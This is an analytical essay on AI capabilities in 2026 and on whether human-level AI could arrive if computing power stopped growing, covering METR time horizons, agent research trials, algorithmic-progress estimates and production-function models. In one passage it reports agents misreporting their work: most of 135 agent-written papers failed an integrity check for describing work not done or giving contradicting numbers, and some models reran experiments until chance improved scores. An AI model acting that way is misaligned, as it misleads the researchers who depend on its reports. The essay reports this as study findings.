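### What current systems can do

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, uses as its main measure the 50 per cent time horizon, introduced by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025). They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and had AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50 per cent chance of completing. The best models reached about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was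 doubling about every 3.6 months.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated an earlier METR analysis while allowing for errors in the times recorded for humans. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent, but the horizons could be 2.3 times too high or too low if the people METR timed were unusually slow or fast.

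Agents can also beat experts at some tasks in which a computer scores every attempt. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from AI research, such as speeding up the training of a small language model and using a weaker model to train a stronger one. It also lists AlphaEvolve, a 2025 system that improved on earlier results in mathematics and computing. In AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes changes to programs and a computer tests each one. A search like this may need many attempts for each success, so it can take far more computation than a single answer from the same model.

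### Where they fall short

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. Research is a good place to look for this gap because it involves both running experiments correctly, which is largely checkable, and choosing worthwhile ones, which is not.

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two AI papers that were not yet public. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and access to graphics processors for experiments. The papers' original researchers then graded the results on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both of which meant rejection. The agents did all the engineering without help, running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashed machines, which surprised most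 of the colleagues who had made predictions. But they dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, based on small, poorly chosen tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading, but other tests point the same way. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two models 3,000 hours of graphics processor time each to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published and the models had not seen. The technique from the better model, GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved at most 15 per cent of the human technique's gain once Owen and Bye allowed for its slower training. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine agents each wrote 15 follow-up papers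 on questions from scientists at American national laboratories. None of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, mostly because they described work the agents had not done or gave numbers that contradicted the records.

METR's new tests included some that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and that its staff found none of them useful. The horizons may also flatter the models when it comes to ordinary work. According to Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates extrapolated from METR's results are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own research work, and 41 times as long as Google's. (Both comparisons use tasks that a model completes 80 per cent of the time,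 a stricter standard than METR's usual one.)

### Missing methods or missing compute

One explanation is that nobody has found the right training method for open-ended work. Reinforcement learning depends on scoring many attempts at a task. A computer can score a proof or a piece of code in seconds, but nobody has an equally reliable way to score the choice of a research question. If this explanation is right, more compute will mainly improve abilities that are already strong.

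Giving the agents ten times as much money would probably have changed little. Kirgis and colleagues found that one agent used just over a third of its budget for the model and the other about 40 per cent, although the researchers had encouraged both to use the rest. When automated reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of starting again. Adding agents may not help much either, since Maier reports that the 936 agents were reliable at checking one another's results but had few new ideas.

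There is also evidence that a change of method can improve capability more than a larger training run does. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, compares several models by their pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and by an index of general capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than the company's o3 model (0.876 versus 0.902), but o3, which had been through much more reinforcement learning, scored higher on the index (149 versus 137). Reinforcement learning also uses compute, so the comparison does not fully separate the effect of method from that of compute.

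The other explanation is that the methods are adequate and the models need more training. The unspent budgets are evidence only about the compute used to run models, and a model with more training might have known how to spend the money. Judgement seems to be improving. Newsroom America reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Cotra's horizon length also suggests why judgement might come later than coding. If a model learns from the outcome of a six-day project instead of a ten-minute exercise, each lesson takes almost 900 times as long, so training would take almost 900 times as much compute for the same number of lessons at the same speed.

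A company could help to separate the two explanations by training a series of models with the same method, each with ten times the compute of the last, and having experts grade their research without knowing which model wrote it. If the grades kept rising, compute would be the better explanation. If they levelled off while coding scores kept climbing, a method would probably be missing. A reliable automatic judge of research would also be informative, since companies could then apply reinforcement learning directly to open-ended work. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' own reviewing program rejected every draft in fifteen rounds, but both papers deserved rejection, so the result doesn't show whether the program would have recognised a good one.

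The two explanations may not be fully separable. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses methods that help little in small training runs but a great deal in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a method makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A researcher who tried it only at the smaller scale might well discard it, as a researcher in 1989 would probably have discarded AlexNet's output rule. If open-ended research needs such a method, past limits on compute are part of the reason it is still missing. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes the related point that researchers without compute cannot find out which of their ideas work.

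Both explanations concern how people find and train the program, and neither gives much reason to think that the finished program would be too large for today's computers. On Nesov's guesses, a model could be 40,000 times larger than Claude Opus 4 and still fit in the memory of the large data centre. Such a model would have more than a hundred parameters per synapse in the brain, even on the highest of the usual synapse counts, and the data centre could still produce 50 tokens per second. The program might need more than that, but the failures of AI systems in 2026 are not evidence that it does.

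### How Moravec's forecast turned out

In arithmetic speed, the gaming PC in Byrnes's example came close to Moravec's forecast of cheap brain-level hardware in the 2020s, but its memory fell much further short. Its graphics card has 24 gigabytes, about 1/4,000 of the 100 terabytes that Moravec's guess implies for the brain.

AI also became broadly capable in the 2020s, as Moravec would have hoped, but not on cheap machines. The gaming PC is more than fast enough to do the arithmetic for an Opus model at 50 tokens per second, but the model would need about 150 times the memory of its graphics card. Training such a model with 10²⁶ FLOP would take the PC about 38,000 years. Moravec's guess that robots would need training computers perhaps a thousand times more powerful than their own was much too low for models like these.

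Capable models arrived when hardware reached about 10¹⁴ calculations per second, and they run at roughly that speed themselves. This matches his estimate for the brain but doesn't confirm it, because companies choose the size of a model partly according to what their chips can serve at a reasonable price. The commenter who guessed 800 billion active parameters worked this out entirely from the chips' memory and the cost of running them. If chips had been ten times slower, companies would probably have built smaller models, and we don't know how much less capable those would have been.

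## Whether human-level AI could arrive if computing power stopped growing

Companies fit their models to the chips they can get, so if computing power stopped growing, any further progress would have to come from better algorithms and training data. How much progress these allowed would depend partly on what exactly had stopped growing.

### Three kinds of freeze

In a chip freeze, engineers stop designing better chips but factories keep making the existing ones, so computing power keeps growing, but more slowly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, about 70 per cent of today's capacity was added in the past year. If factories kept adding the same amount every year and nothing wore out, capacity would be eight times as large after ten years.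 Chips would probably get cheaper too, because factories that never had to change their equipment for a new design could spread its cost over more chips.

In a stock freeze, the world's total computing capacity stays constant and factories only replace chips that fail. One project could still grow by taking chips from other uses. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, while experiments took the rest. Such a company could make its final run about ten times larger if it gave up its experiments. It could also free up chips by serving fewer customers, or gain them by merging with a competitor.

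A project can also train for longer. With the same chips, a run of a year does four times as much arithmetic as a run of three months, but it commits the project to the methods it had at the start. What counts is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency grows at a continuous rate *g* and the model must be ready by a certain date, a run of length *T* provides effective compute in proportion to:

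T × e^(−gT)

This is largest when T = 1/*g*, so longer runs help most when algorithms improve slowly. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, *g* is about 1.8 and the best run lasts just under seven months. If it only doubles each year, the best run lasts about 17 months.

A project cap would let the world's computing capacity keep growing but limit each project to a fixed amount. Many more projects could then try different methods and copy the ones that worked. The effect depends heavily on what counts towards the cap. A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP that covered only single training runs would have permitted most of the Claude models of 2026. A Chinese account of Kaplan's article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), adds that he thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding that figure in one run, even without limiting the speed of its research.

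Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the research instead. Each company would log the processor hours of every job, and in their example, research on new capabilities falls from 66 to 20 per cent of the company's compute. Progress would be much harder under such a cap, because it limits the compute used for discovery as well as for training.

### How fast algorithms improve

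Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by plotting a model's ability against its training compute. Better software shifts the curve, so a model needs less compute to reach the same ability, or reaches a higher ability with the same compute. Software here includes the training data.

The difficulty is to find a measure of ability that works for models released years apart, since most tests soon become too easy. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into one scale. A model's score on a test depends on the difference between the model's ability and the test's difficulty, so they could compare models that had never taken the same test. They then used the formula:

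C = k ln F + b

*C* is a model's ability, *F* is its training compute, *k* is how much ability rises with compute, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of *k* is 0.168, the average across three families of Meta's Llama models. The models in each family differ in size but share a training method. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given ability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

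The same figures give a rough estimate of progress without growth in computing power. The leading models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Algorithms alone would have provided about 0.3 units a year, a little over half the actual pace. But this estimate is shaky, because one Llama family implies that algorithms improve fourfold a year and another implies twentyfold. The full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues also had too little data to check whether the rate is the same for small and large training runs.

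Other estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected range from 1.5-fold a year for pretraining small models to tenfold a year for the whole process. The forum post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues for a much higher figure, based on how quickly later models match an earlier one with less compute. A reader objected that some of the earlier models, such as xAI's Grok 3, had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for poor algorithms. Such models are easy to improve on, but in a freeze the leading companies would have to improve on models that were already efficient.

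Kaplan, who can see Anthropic's unpublished results, writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. *my picture of the present in ai* guesses that algorithms account for 60 to 80 per cent of progress. To show how much reinforcement learning can add after pretraining, Kaplan uses three versions of Claude Sonnet released between June 2024 and February 2025. They had almost the same pretraining loss, but 机器之心 reports that their score on Anthropic's index of ability rose from 130 to 140.5.

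However, all of these gains came while computing power was growing. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies use it to run experiments, produce training data and do reinforcement learning. A fairly small training run can result from research that used a great deal of compute. The share of past progress that came from algorithms therefore doesn't show how much algorithms would have improved if compute for research, as well as for training, had stayed constant.

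### Gains that need a large computer

By an earlier estimate, the training of language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions responsible by removing them from small networks and measuring how much more compute the networks needed. Together, the inventions they tested improved efficiency less than tenfold. They estimated that others they could not test would add less than another tenfold. In small networks, they could therefore explain an improvement of less than a hundredfold over eleven years, or about 1.5-fold a year.

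Most of the rest seems to come from the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one word at a time. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the training runs of 2023 and added the effect of a better rule for dividing compute between a larger network and more data. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to transformers and the better rule made up 88 per cent of the gains they could account for. They extrapolated a long way to get this figure, since their largest networks had fewer than 30 million parameters.

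If they are right, some of the progress that looks like a steady stream of inventions came from one invention, the transformer, becoming more valuable as training runs grew about fourfold a year. If computing power stopped growing, the transformer's advantage would stay at the level it has reached at today's scale.

Training has still become more efficient at a fixed, small scale. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined published training methods from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public training data from each year, using at most 10¹⁹ FLOP per model. Better methods made training 3.7 times as efficient, and better data made it 12 times as efficient. If these gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or nearly twofold a year. Some of this gain may also depend on hardware, if people used larger models to select the data.

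Published methods may also explain only part of the progress. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply to a post about algorithmic progress, gives the example of Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model. Gopher matched two families of 2023 models on a common-sense test with about a tenth of their compute, and nothing in its published description obviously explains why.

Davidson accepts that gains of this kind make progress without new hardware less likely, but argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that the effect is small. Suppose a company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026, and the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match the newer model. The company would report a gain of about 3.3-fold. To measure the gain without growth in compute, it would have to train a model using the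 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match that smaller model, the gain is 2.5-fold. Davidson made these numbers up, but they illustrate why a company that compares its models every year overstates progress less than someone who looks back over a decade.

The bias towards large computers may also be partly a choice. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies may have looked for methods that work well in large training runs because they expected their own runs to grow. In a freeze they would have reason to look for other methods. Engineers would also have less work to do to keep up with new hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that it takes a lot of work to keep chips busy as they get faster and companies connect more of them. This work doesn't show up as algorithmic progress because it only prevents efficiency from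 falling. If the hardware stayed the same, it could raise efficiency instead, though not by much, since a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed this way.

### Closing a thousandfold gap

Suppose human-level AI needs 1,000 times as much effective compute as the largest available project can provide, and actual compute stays constant. If efficiency improves by the same factor *g* every year, the time needed is:

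years = ln 1,000 / ln g

If algorithms improved sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, they would close the gap in 3.9 years. At twofold a year, close to the rate in Patel and Han's small networks, it would take about 10 years, and at 1.5-fold it would take 17. At fiftyfold, the top of Ho and colleagues' range, it would take less than two years, while at the bottom of the range algorithms would never close the gap.

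The thousandfold gap is only an example, because nobody knows how much effective compute human-level AI needs. If present methods lack something essential, it might be that no amount would be enough.

The assumption of a constant rate matters at least as much as the rate itself. Suppose efficiency improves sixfold in the first year, but each later year's gain, measured in orders of magnitude, is 20 per cent smaller than the last. Closing the gap then takes about 6.5 years, compared with 3.9 at a constant rate. If each year's gain is 30 per cent smaller than the last, the total improvement never reaches 400-fold and the gap never closes.

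There is good reason to expect algorithmic progress to slow somewhat, because the inputs to research have all been growing too. Cunningham and colleagues use rough figures in which algorithmic efficiency, the number of researchers and the compute for experiments each grow about threefold a year. They infer that research effort has to grow about as fast as efficiency for progress to remain steady. In the simplest model with this property, if effort stopped growing, efficiency would rise by a constant amount each year instead of a constant factor. After ten years it would be about 12 times today's level, compared with 59,000 times if it kept tripling every year.

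A compute freeze would not stop all of this growth, because companies could still hire more people and use better AI systems. Much therefore depends on how well researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments.

### More researchers but no more chips

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function, a formula that gives the output for any combination of inputs:

Y = (aK^r + (1−a)L^r)^(1/r)

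Here *Y* is the speed of algorithmic progress, *K* is the compute available for experiments and *L* is research labour. The number *a* sets the weight of compute relative to labour, and *r* determines how easily one can replace the other. In this example, *Y*, *K* and *L* all equal 1 today, *a* is 0.5, and *K* stays constant. If *r* is negative, L^r shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so the speed can never exceed 0.5^(1/r). This limit is 0.5^(−5), or 32 times today's speed, when *r* is −0.2, and twice today's speed when *r* is −1.

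| | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |
| r = −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| r = −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| r = −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The table gives the speed of progress compared with today's, not how far research can go. Even with r = −1, researchers in a freeze could eventually reach human-level AI if improvements did not become too hard to find. The formula matters most for judging whether many artificial researchers could reach it quickly.

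Epoch AI doubted that they could. It cited an estimate for American manufacturing that corresponds to r = −0.4, and expected any acceleration from software alone to end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Running experiments takes compute, and as the easy discoveries run out, each new one takes more experiments.

Davidson replied in a 2025 note for Forethought that factories are a poor guide. Economists estimate *r* from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital changes by a factor of about two, whereas artificial researchers might increase labour a millionfold. Those estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. The median guess of eight AI researchers surveyed was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best. Extra researchers could also design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and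 learn more from small ones.

Davidson's most interesting argument is that compute is not quite the right input to hold constant, because when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic could answer that the useful experiments are those nearly as large as the biggest training runs, and that their number would stay constant in a freeze. Davidson replies that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute, so researchers could run fewer and fewer experiments of that size, yet progress has not slowed.

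The most valuable change that Gundlach and colleagues found is worth much less in small networks, which supports the sceptic's view. But they detected the growing advantage of transformers in networks that a university could afford, by training several sizes and comparing the trends. Small experiments can therefore reveal some methods that help only at large scale. Somebody searching for a new method would find this harder, though, because Gundlach and colleagues already knew that transformers had succeeded.

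Davidson concluded that *r* is most likely between −0.2 and 0. In that range, compute hardly limits progress at first and becomes a serious constraint only after research labour has grown about 100,000-fold. He gave a 10 to 40 per cent chance that efficiency could improve 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labour replaces compute in AI research. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over those years, so if one can easily replace the other, companies should have used far more compute per researcher.

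They found that companies responded strongly, which implies that *r* is about 0.6. When *r* is positive, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. They then repeated the estimate using the number of near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. This time, labour and experiments appeared to be almost perfect complements, which means that adding researchers without adding experiments would barely speed up progress.

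Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and no yearly figures for research compute, so their data cannot show which version is right. They assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. As they acknowledge, this implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, so their second result is especially unreliable. But the estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite for the same company and year suggests that experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs.

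The weight *a* gets less attention than *r*, but it may matter just as much. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a Forethought paper by Davidson and Tom Houlden, cites interviews in which AI researchers guessed that having a tenth of their compute would slow them down by 40 per cent. With r = −0.2 and a = 0.5, the formula gives a slowdown of 72 per cent. To match the researchers' guess, *a* would have to be about 0.18, which would raise the limit on speed from 32 to more than 4,000. The researchers may well be wrong, but the formula is not a strong argument for either side if one such guess can change its limit a hundredfold.

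### AI systems as the researchers

Companies can't hire a thousand times as many people, so labour on that scale would have to come from AI. In a stock freeze or under a cap on research compute, AI systems doing research would share chips with the experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. This suggests the models are useful, but a share can't keep growing at that rate for long. Once it stops growing, a company could get more artificial labour only by making its models cleverer or able to run on less compute.

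Davidson and Houlden consider an AI that could replace each researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, which would provide 900 times as much labour. With compute constant, they expect software to improve about eight times as fast as it did between 2020 and 2024, with a range from two to 32. The central estimate is close to what the production function gives for r = −0.2. They also estimate that, if this AI took 10²⁸ FLOP to train, algorithms could become about four orders of magnitude more efficient before they learned as efficiently as people do, and perhaps improve well beyond that.

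Existing AI is some way from replacing researchers, although it has improved quickly on a test of reproducing research results. It succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and reached nearly the maximum score fifteen months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. *my picture of the present in ai* estimates that AI makes engineers 1.6 times as fast but speeds up AI progress by only 15 to 20 per cent, because engineering is only part of the labour and progress also depends on other inputs.

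METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal company data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who says that a very large part of the acceleration appears to come from using compute more efficiently, not from using more of it.

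This is the most encouraging evidence that AI could keep progressing during a freeze, but outsiders can check little of it because Anthropic withheld most of what METR found most informative. Anthropic's computing power was also growing at the time, and Tadepalli attributes much of the acceleration to research compute, which a freeze would hold constant.

Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI's help could make progress accelerate with no growth in compute or human labour. They measured progress with Epoch AI's index of ability, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. For progress to accelerate, they calculated, each additional point would have to make research 15 per cent more productive. In early 2025, AI had no clear effect on engineers' speed. Models then gained about 16 points, and Anthropic's staff reported becoming four times as productive. That works out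 at 9 per cent per point, which is below the 15 per cent required.

If computing power stopped growing, AI's help at 9 per cent would reduce the slowdown in progress but not make progress accelerate. The staff's estimate is probably too high, so the true figure is probably lower. But each point seems to add more than the one before, so AI may still reach the threshold for acceleration later.

Owen and Bye's test of inventing a training technique suggests that AI systems lack more than compute. Even with thousands of hours of processor time, GPT-5.6 Sol fell far short of the human technique's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved only 2 per cent of it. Two newer models that already had information about the technique did better, but still did not fully solve the task. One technique is a small sample, and models are improving quickly. But if these results are typical, the AI systems of 2026 can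 supply a lot of the labour of running and refining experiments, but much less of the labour of inventing new methods.

Cunningham and colleagues show that if training consists of two necessary steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them, then even eliminating all the compute used by that step would only double training efficiency. Progress would speed up for a while and then depend entirely on the other step. AI might also become very good at tasks with checkable answers, including much of AI research, without improving as much at the other mental work that human-level AI must do.

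### A method that needs little compute

All these estimates concern improvements to roughly the present kind of AI. Byrnes argued in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that human-level AI will come not from large language models but from a method nobody has discovered yet, which learns more like the brain does. He expects this method to need so little compute that a small group could train it. If he is right, none of the three freezes would make much difference, because the necessary hardware already exists.

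The human brain is a good argument that human-level AI could arrive even if computing power stopped growing. If the brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it uses only about 10²⁴ FLOP to reach adulthood, and many companies and universities could afford a training run of that size. The brain also learns from far less text than a language model does.

But the brain shows what a finished method can do, and the first version people build may be far less efficient. A newborn's brain also starts with what evolution built into it, and researchers might need a lot of compute to find an equally good starting point. They could even find the right method and drop it, as researchers in 1989 would probably have dropped AlexNet's output rule. If a brain-like method also looks better than its rivals only at large scale, finding it could take many large experiments, even if the finished system needs little compute to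 train.

A great many people have had enough computing power for small experiments for years, and none has found such a method, which also counts somewhat against Byrnes. He can reply that most researchers work on language models and that neuroscientists have not yet worked out how the brain learns. A freeze would not obstruct that work and might send more people to it, since they could no longer rely on larger computers.

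A cap on the compute that AI projects use would be especially unlikely to stop human-level AI from arriving. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest which uses of compute such a cap should cover. They would rather count too much than too little, but they treat activities that need little computation as negligible.
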